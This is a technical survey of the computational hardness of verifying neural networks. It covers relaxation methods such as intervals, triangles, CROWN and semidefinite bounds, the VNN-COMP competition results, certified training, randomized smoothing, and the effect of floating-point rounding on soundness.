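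A network in a feedback loop can be hard to verify because of the rest of the loop. Some engineers train a ReLU network V to certify stability, like the Lyapunov certificates discussed earlier. V must decrease along every path the system can follow. *Hyperlyve* (2026) concludes that verifying this decrease is coNP-complete, and derives the hardness from the theorem of Murty and Kabadi that Braatz and colleagues used for μ. Where V has slope 1 in every variable, its rate of change is the sum of the right-hand sides of the system's equations, and that sum can be any quadratic function.

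### Few switches, few inputs

Many ReLUs in a real network cannot change state within the given box. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, ReLU(x + 2) is always on and can be replaced by x + 2. A neuron that is on for some inputs in the box and off for others is called unstable. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of states, and checking each one takes one linear program, so the problem is easy when k is small. For k = 20, that is at most about a million linear programs. In the network built from a 3-SAT formula, every ReLU(2x − 1) and every ReLU(1 − s) is unstable.

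Exact verification is also easier when a network has few inputs. If it has two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a line in the plane. A hundred such lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of neuron states. The network is linear on each region, so solving at most 5,051 linear programs gives the exact answer. With ten inputs, each neuron switches along a hyperplane, and 100 hyperplanes can create up to about 19 trillion regions.

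*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes this enumeration for any depth. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the work grows roughly like n to the power hd. The paper also shows that the exponent cannot be improved much, because for a fixed number of layers it must grow at least in proportion to d. This result rests on the exponential time hypothesis, the widely held assumption that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case.

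For one hidden layer, the proof encodes the search for a clique, a set of k vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. Each vertex has one of k colours, and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. The vertices are labelled with whole numbers chosen so that no two pairs of labels have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. The network has only k inputs, one for each colour. Three ReLUs can form a narrow spike, so the network can add 1 whenever an input equals the label of a vertex of its colour, and 1 more whenever the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the labels at the ends of an edge. The output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 only if the inputs are the labels of a clique. A verification method whose running time did not depend heavily on the number of inputs would therefore find small cliques faster than the hypothesis allows.

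The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and 300 neurons, arranged in six hidden layers of 50. The formula gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. That is much less than 2³⁰⁰, about 10⁹⁰, but it does not predict the running time. Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of these networks, because the search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

Exact verification is hard even for a network with one input if the depth is unlimited. By contrast, μ can be computed exactly in polynomial time when the number of uncertain scalars is fixed, however often each scalar appears. With one scalar, for example, the determinant is a polynomial in that scalar, so it has at most as many zeros as its degree. The output of a one-input network can bend far more often. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the result into the same two neurons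 again doubles the number of peaks, so L layers of two neurons each produce 2ᴸ straight pieces.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses such folding to show that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one input and only four neurons per layer. The proof encodes a truth assignment as a single number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The output of a ReLU network cannot jump, so it could not match the first binary digit, which changes abruptly at 1/2. In base 4, the gap between numbers that start with 1 and numbers that start with 3 gives the output room to move from one value to the other.

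The input can be any number between 0 and 1, so the network must also reject numbers that do not encode an assignment. Bournez and colleagues built a part with two neurons per layer whose output is zero only near the 2ⁿ valid numbers. The network then extracts the digits and tests the clauses one after another. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, because the output then either never decreases or never increases as the input grows. The complexity for widths 2 and 3 is an open question.

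### Other activation functions and architectures

Sigmoid and tanh, two older activation functions, are smooth and use the exponential function. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac et al. (2023) proved that an algorithm for exact verification with these functions exists if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski had asked whether the second algorithm exists, and the question was still open in 2023.

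Practical verifiers compute with limited precision and need not settle such borderline cases. *Iterated Narrow Networks* therefore considers an easier task, where either answer counts as correct if the output is within a small margin of the threshold. This task remains hard for networks six neurons wide with the common smooth activation functions.

Networks on chips often use numbers with only a few bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that verifying them can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The class of such problems, PSPACE, contains NP and probably much more. The result assumes that the forbidden outputs are described by operations on individual bits. For the usual conditions, which are linear inequalities, *The Complexity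 of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that the problem stays in NP, so accounting for rounding does not put it in a harder complexity class. Verifiers that ignore rounding can certify a network that produces forbidden outputs on the chip.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are much harder to verify because they read sequences of any length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) showed that no algorithm can decide in general whether some input makes a transformer encoder give a certain output. The question becomes decidable with fixed-width numbers, but in some of the cases studied it is still NEXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even if P equals NP.

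Feeding a network's output back into it has a similar effect. Consider the problem of deciding whether the output of a looped network four neurons wide ever crosses a threshold. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks*, this is NP-hard if the limit on the number of rounds is written in unary (as a row of tally marks), NEXP-hard (the same class as before) if it is written in ordinary digits, and undecidable if there is no limit.

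### How close a fast method can come

Froese and colleagues note that estimating a network's largest output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, because it is hard even to tell whether the maximum is above zero. Fu's theorem on real μ uses the same argument, but μ = 0 has a physical meaning, while the zero point of a network's output is arbitrary because changing one bias shifts it.

A construction by Soltanalian gives a more meaningful limit. It resembles the network N above, but applies each variable's penalty once for every place the variable occurs in the formula. The largest output is then exactly proportional to the greatest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than 90 percent of the clauses. Estimating the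 largest output to within 5 percent is therefore NP-hard.

The closest counterpart of μ is the smallest change to a given input that makes the network fail, since 1/μ is the size of the smallest destabilizing error. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest such change within a factor of (1 − o(1))·ln n. Here the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs, n is the number of neurons, and o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.2. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, even some algorithms that take much longer than polynomial time cannot achieve this approximation.

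Their proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a list so that together they contain every element. Each set becomes an input, and all the inputs start at 0. Raising an input to 1 selects its set, and the output becomes positive only when the selected sets contain every element. The total change in the inputs then roughly equals the number of sets selected. The proof counts a maximum of several numbers as one neuron. Building the maximum from ReLUs takes more neurons, which would reduce the factor to a smaller multiple of ln n.

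Because it is NP-hard to tell whether the output is ever positive, it is also hard to approximate the smallest change that makes the network fail. If the output is never positive, no change causes a failure and the smallest change is infinite. A method with any guaranteed factor would have to return infinity in this case and no other, which would solve the NP-hard problem. Approximation is still hard when a failure always exists. Suppose we add one input t that starts at 0, and one neuron that makes the output positive once t slightly exceeds some huge number R. The smallest change is then either moderate or larger than R, and telling these cases apart is as hard as before. So no fast method can guarantee any factor, even one that grows exponentially, just as for real μ.

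This argument needs an extremely large number in the network, whereas the one by Weng and colleagues uses only ordinary weights. Separate complex unknowns are easier to handle than either of these problems, because the D-scaling bound is guaranteed to be within a certain factor of the exact value, although that factor grows with the number of unknowns.

A tiny change to Fu's matrices could remove the zeros on which the proof depends, but a hard network can stay hard to verify after small random changes to its weights. Soltanalian added independent random noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, to every weight and bias of a hard network with weights of at most 1. The difference in output between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas grows in proportion to the number of clauses m. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at a lower rate, so the noise changes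 the right answer with a probability of at most e^(−m/8).

Soltanalian concludes that no exact verifier can run in polynomial expected time on every network after such noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. The theorem still concerns networks built to encode a formula, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

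## What bounds do neural network verifiers use, and how large are their gaps?

Neural network verifiers compute lower and upper bounds on the largest value of the unwanted output, as μ software does for μ. An attack gives the lower bound by searching the box of allowed inputs for one that produces a forbidden output. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the unwanted output fastest and puts it back in the box whenever it leaves. A relaxation gives the upper bound. If that bound is below the threshold, the network is safe on the whole box.

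A network with two neurons is enough to compare the relaxations by hand:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1.

The function is convex, so it is largest at a corner of the box. The four corners give 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the true maximum is 2.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a range for every number in the network, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer lie within r of a centre c, the layer's weighted sums lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where b is the bias and |W| holds the absolute values of the weights W. A ReLU then turns the range from l to u into the range from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0). This takes little more computation than running the network twice.

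In the example both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU is at most 2 and the bound on f is 4. This is twice the true maximum, because the first sum reaches 2 only if x2 = 1 and the second only if x2 = −1. The ranges do not reflect that the two neurons share an input. In a deep network the error also accumulates, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

### The triangle

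Over a range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the graph of a ReLU is a line with one bend. The smallest convex region that contains it is a triangle with three sides:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

All three conditions are linear, so finding the largest output of the relaxed network is a linear program. In the example l = −2 and u = 2, and the upper side is y ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

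f ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This time x2 cancels, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. The remaining error arises at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where the triangle allows each ReLU an output of 1.5 for an input of 1.

The triangles require l and u for every neuron. Computing the tightest values takes two more linear programs per neuron, and large networks have millions of neurons. CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids these linear programs by using one line above each ReLU and one below it. Starting at the output, it replaces each neuron with the appropriate line, layer by layer, until it has a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute. The calculation above uses the same substitution, so CROWN also gives 3.

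The lower line can be y ≥ az for any slope a between 0 and 1, and the choice affects the bound. The true minimum of f is 0. Slope 1/2 for both neurons gives f ≥ x1 ≥ −1, while slope 0 gives the exact bound f ≥ 0. Fast-Lin, the earlier method of Weng and colleagues, always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, here 1/2. CROWN chooses the slope separately for each neuron, and its successor α-CROWN improves all the slopes by gradient steps, much as μ software improves D.

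### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that, for ReLU networks, no method that relaxes each neuron separately can give a tighter bound than the linear program built from triangles. Solving the dual problem instead, as several methods did, cannot give a tighter bound either, because its optimal value is the same.

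They then solved that linear program exactly for real networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The networks in the table below have two hidden layers of 100 neurons and classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. An attacker may change each pixel by up to ε, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The percentages are the share of test images that the network gets wrong, or for which a method cannot rule out an error.

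| Training | ε | No attack | PGD attack | Exact solver, up to an hour | Triangles | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.1 | 20.4 | 20.4 to 48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 16.3 to 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| To tighten the bound | 0.1 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |

For the network trained against attacks, the search finds a harmful change for about 16 percent of the images, while the triangle relaxation leaves 62 percent without a proof. The best possible method of this type therefore leaves about 46 percent of the images undecided. Even the exact solver, which treats each ReLU's state as a yes-or-no variable, ran out of time on 18 percent.

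Salman and colleagues also measured the smallest change to an image that fools the network, the counterpart of 1/μ. For MNIST networks that were not trained to tighten the bounds, the change PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the change the relaxations could certify. These figures are rough because they tested only ten images per dataset, but the gaps are much wider than the 12.7 percent average for ONERA's real μ problems before splitting.

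The barrier applies only when each neuron's relaxation involves just its total input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) instead relaxes each neuron together with all the separate inputs that make up z. In the example, x1 is at most 1, so x1 + x2 ≤ 1 + x2. Since 1 + x2 is never negative, ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2, and in the same way ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two bounds gives f ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without considering the two neurons jointly.

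A fast algorithm that uses such inequalities outperformed the strongest possible algorithm subject to the barrier. This approach is also limited, because finding the tightest convex relaxation of a whole network is as hard as solving the verification problem exactly.

### A ReLU as an uncertain gain

A ReLU multiplies its input by 1 if the input is positive and by 0 if it is negative. If we ignore how the multiplier depends on the input, the ReLU becomes an uncertain gain, y = δz, where δ is a real number between 0 and 1. We can then collect all the ReLUs in Δ and all the weights in M, as with the mass on a spring. Signals in a feedforward network never return to an earlier layer, so the ReLUs alone cannot make I − MΔ singular. We therefore ask about performance, meaning how large the output can become for inputs of a given size.

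To match the μ problem exactly, write y = (z + p)/2. The uncertain gain allows p to be any multiple of z between −z and z, so

p² ≤ z².

An uncertainty block of size 1 satisfies the same inequality between its output and its input. D-scaling multiplies each block's inequality by a positive weight dᵢ², and the multipliers for a network weight its inequalities in the same way.

Manfred Morari, who co-wrote the 1994 proof that computing μ is NP-hard, later helped extend this method to neural networks. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, describe the allowed inputs, the activation functions and the forbidden outputs by quadratic inequalities, each with a multiplier. By the S-procedure, a standard tool of robust control, the network is safe if some choice of multipliers makes a certain matrix negative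 semidefinite. The search for multipliers is a semidefinite program, a convex problem of the same family as the search for D.

The method also restores much of what the uncertain gain ignores. For a real ReLU, p is |z|, so p² equals z², and the multiplier may then be negative as well as positive. The conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z exclude the wrong choice of gain. Finally, all neurons apply the same function, whose slope is never below 0 or above 1, so any two neurons i and j satisfy

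(yi − yj)(yi − yj − (zi − zj)) ≤ 0.

Each such pair gets its own multiplier. In μ analysis, a repeated unknown similarly lets D have extra entries that link its copies. Fazlyab and colleagues report that these links matter most in deep networks. Their framework also covers smooth functions such as tanh by enclosing them between straight lines.

For f, with y1 and y2 the outputs of the two neurons and z1 and z2 their inputs, suitable multipliers are 0.707 for each neuron, 0.854 for x1 and 0.354 for x2. With these, the expression

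1 + √2 − y1 − y2 + 0.707·[y1(y1 − z1) + y2(y2 − z2)] − 0.854(1 − x1²) − 0.354(1 − x2²)

equals a sum of squares, up to rounding of the multipliers:

0.5(x1 − 1)² + 0.354(y1 + y2 − x1 − √2)² + 0.354(y1 − y2 − x2)².

It is therefore never negative. In the actual network, the term in square brackets is zero, and 1 − x1² and 1 − x2² are not negative inside the box. So y1 + y2 is at most 1 + √2, about 2.41. This semidefinite bound is tighter than the triangles' bound of 3 but still above the true maximum.

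The reason is the same as for the gap between μ and D-scaling. Two hypothetical states of the network illustrate it. One has inputs (1, 1) and neuron outputs (1.71, 0.71), and the other has inputs (1, −1) and neuron outputs (0.71, 1.71). Neither state is possible, because y1(y1 − z1) must be 0 but is −0.5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Averaged over the pair, though, every constraint holds, including the one that links the two neurons, and the average output is 2.41. The relaxation only requires the constraints to hold on average, so it treats such a pair like a single valid state.

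Semidefinite programs take a lot of compute to solve because the matrix has a row for every neuron. The fastest verifiers use linear bounds and make up for their looseness by splitting the problem into cases.

### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

Branch and bound for a ReLU network usually cuts the problem according to whether a neuron's input is positive or negative, since the neuron is linear on each side. One cut can be enough for one half of the inputs and useless for the other. Where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, and the triangle for the second gives f ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2. Where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x1 + x2, and the bound is

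f ≤ x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 ≤ 3,

which is no better than before. The program therefore cuts this half again, by the sign of x1 − x2. If both neurons are on, f = 2x1 ≤ 2. If only the first is on, f = x1 + x2 ≤ 2. The bound is now 2 on all three pieces, and the corner (1, 1) attains it.

The verifier α,β-CROWN does this on graphics processors, which can bound many pieces at once. Its β part uses each sign condition without solving a linear program. On a piece where z ≤ 0, the quantity −βz is nonnegative for every β ≥ 0, so the program can add it to the upper bound, with β as another multiplier, and search for the β that makes the result smallest.

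Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition, in which the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. The 2025 round had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 round had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total. α,β-CROWN came first, deciding 3,164 of the problems (94 percent) with 1,982 proofs of safety and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

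SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, gives a rough idea of what splitting adds. It runs a PGD attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting. It decided 46 percent of the problems and proved only 544 safe. Part of the difference from entrants that split is due to SuperSimple running without a graphics processor.

These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Problems decided |
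|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Networks that encode 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 of 100 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

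The collision-avoidance networks come from *Reluplex*. Some verification problems on them once took days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three verifiers solved all of these problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

The 3-SAT benchmark, based on the hardness proof, encodes random formulas with up to 100 variables as networks with one hidden layer. Four verifiers got every answer right. This doesn't conflict with NP-hardness, because modern methods can easily solve formulas of this size.

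The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table, VGG-16, has 138 million, and α,β-CROWN settled every problem on it, including some that allowed changes to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 of their 200 problems. Transformers multiply signals by one another, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU. The percentages for the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks understate how often a verifier succeeds on an arbitrary image, because those benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could settle.

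Vibecheck, the runner-up, came within three percent of the winner's score. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and entered it in every benchmark.

### Training the network so that the bound is tight

Verifying a trained network is hard partly because ordinary training does not optimize the bounds a verifier uses. Certified training computes a bound on the worst case for each training image and adjusts the weights to improve it. The simplest version finds this bound with intervals.

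A variant of the example shows both the benefit and the price. Let

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) + ReLU(x1 − w·x2), with w between 0 and 1.

The true maximum over the box is 2 for every w. The interval bound is 2 + 2w, so training that minimizes the bound pushes w towards zero. At w = 0 the bound is exact, but the function has become 2·ReLU(x1), which no longer depends on x2, so the network loses any useful information x2 carried.

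Researchers soften this effect by mixing the bound with other goals. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes two recent methods that combine intervals with attacks. SABR propagates only a small box around the worst point an attack has found. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss under attack. Oddly, intervals are the loosest of the bounds but give better results in training than tighter ones such as CROWN.

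The competition report gives results for six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. Colour values in CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a change of 2/255 is two steps. The verifier was run on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy without attack | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
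| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The undecided images, for which the program found neither a proof nor a harmful change, make up the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The true robust accuracy lies between 66.0 and 72.6 percent for the first network, and between 35.5 and 36.8 percent for the first network at 8/255. For the two networks without such training in the 2019 table, the exact solver left gaps of 28 and 18 points.

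Certified networks are less accurate than ordinary ones even without an attack. Ordinary networks classify well over 90 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while networks certified at 2/255 classify about 84 percent correctly and those certified at 8/255 about 57 percent. At 8/255, the guarantee covers barely a third of the images.

The verifier may be limiting the proven robust accuracy of the wide network at 2/255. It proves fewer images robust for this network than for the standard one, but it leaves more than twice as many undecided, so the wide network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6 percent. The wide network may well be the more robust of the two, but this is currently unknown.

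Kaulen and colleagues automatically tuned training methods across the full trade-off between accuracy and robustness. SABR tended to keep the most standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP tended to give the strongest guarantees when the allowed input change was small. For changes up to 8/255, interval bound propagation was still competitive, and they conclude that progress at that size has stalled.

They also found that researchers commonly choose a method's settings on the same test images they later use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images, the results were always worse, so published figures are somewhat too high.

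Proofs still take a long time even for networks built to make them easy. Checking the SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours and led to the same ranking, which suggests that most images undecided after 100 seconds stay undecided.

### Guarantees by majority vote

Randomized smoothing gives up certainty so that it can handle larger networks. It classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the network returns one class with probability p under normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the most common answer stays the same for every change to the input of Euclidean length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof doesn't depend on the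 network's structure, so it applies to networks of any size.

The probability p has to be estimated by sampling, and the formula for the worst of N random systems applies again. If 459 noisy copies all receive the same class, p is at least 0.99 with 99 percent confidence. With σ = 0.25, the guaranteed radius is then 0.58. Changing each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 2/255 gives a change of length at most 0.43, so the guarantee covers all such changes.

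Unlike random sampling in control, this method covers every change within the radius. But p remains uncertain, so the guarantee can fail with a small, chosen probability. The guarantee also applies to the majority vote rather than the original network, and each answer requires hundreds or thousands of runs.

### Language models

Researchers have verified small parts of language models under small changes to the input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the attention scores in GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. These scores determine how much each word draws on the others. The bounds apply to each of the first two layers separately and hold near a given input. They do not directly cover the text the model writes.

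The method uses polynomial zonotopes, which are sets that can represent products of signals, and takes about a second per input for the first layer. CROWN did better than intervals on smaller models but worse on GPT-2.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses zonotopes to verify language models. According to the paper, verifiers at this scale are usually incomplete, meaning they can prove that a model is safe, but if they find no proof, the model may be either safe or unsafe.

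The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, uses small networks with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifiers examine only the classifier that takes those numbers as input. The task is to show that the classifier still recognises a reworded sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 problems and found a counterexample in 662. Some of these counterexamples may be harmless, because the box of inputs checked around a group of sentences also contains points that no sentence produces.

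*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that checking a property of every reply a language model might write to any prompt could, in the worst case, require trying every prompt if the verifier can only query the model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten pieces. The paper suggests that it is more promising to verify restricted sets of prompts that a formal grammar can describe.

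The same paper argues against forcing a model's output to change slowly with its input, although doing so would make bounds easier to obtain. Such a limit becomes more pessimistic with every layer, and it prevents attention from focusing sharply on a few words, which the model needs for step-by-step procedures. No published work appears to have proved that a large language model's replies satisfy a safety property for all prompts.

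### Rounding errors

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe. The proofs behind the bounds assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so 1 + 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000. A neuron that adds 1, 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 in this order therefore outputs 0, but it outputs 1 if it adds the two large numbers first.

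*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that violated the guarantees of two verifiers. A verifier can prevent this by rounding every bound outwards. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that careful rounding is not enough. It guarantees a bound on the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network computes a rounded output that also depends on the machine and the order of additions. They built networks that detect such details and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Because these networks were designed to fool verifiers, the result concerns tampering more than ordinary accidents, and it matters to anyone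 who accepts a network and its certificate from someone else.

Rounding also complicates judging the competition. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so a proof of safety and a counterexample could both count as correct for the same problem. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. If its output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not treat a proof of safety for the same problem as wrong.

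Ordinary programming errors also cause false answers. An incorrect answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10. NeuralSAT decided 89 percent of the safeNLP problems but scored nothing there because of 86 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. α,β-CROWN received one penalty in the main track, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples that PGD rarely finds.

Some doubtful answers carry no penalty. The tool ACT declared the vision transformers safe in all 200 cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's creators had removed the images for which they could find a harmful change, so almost nothing in it could expose a false proof. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Verifiers must already supply counterexamples that an independent program can check, and Ladner and colleagues name requiring the same for proofs of safety as a long-term goal.
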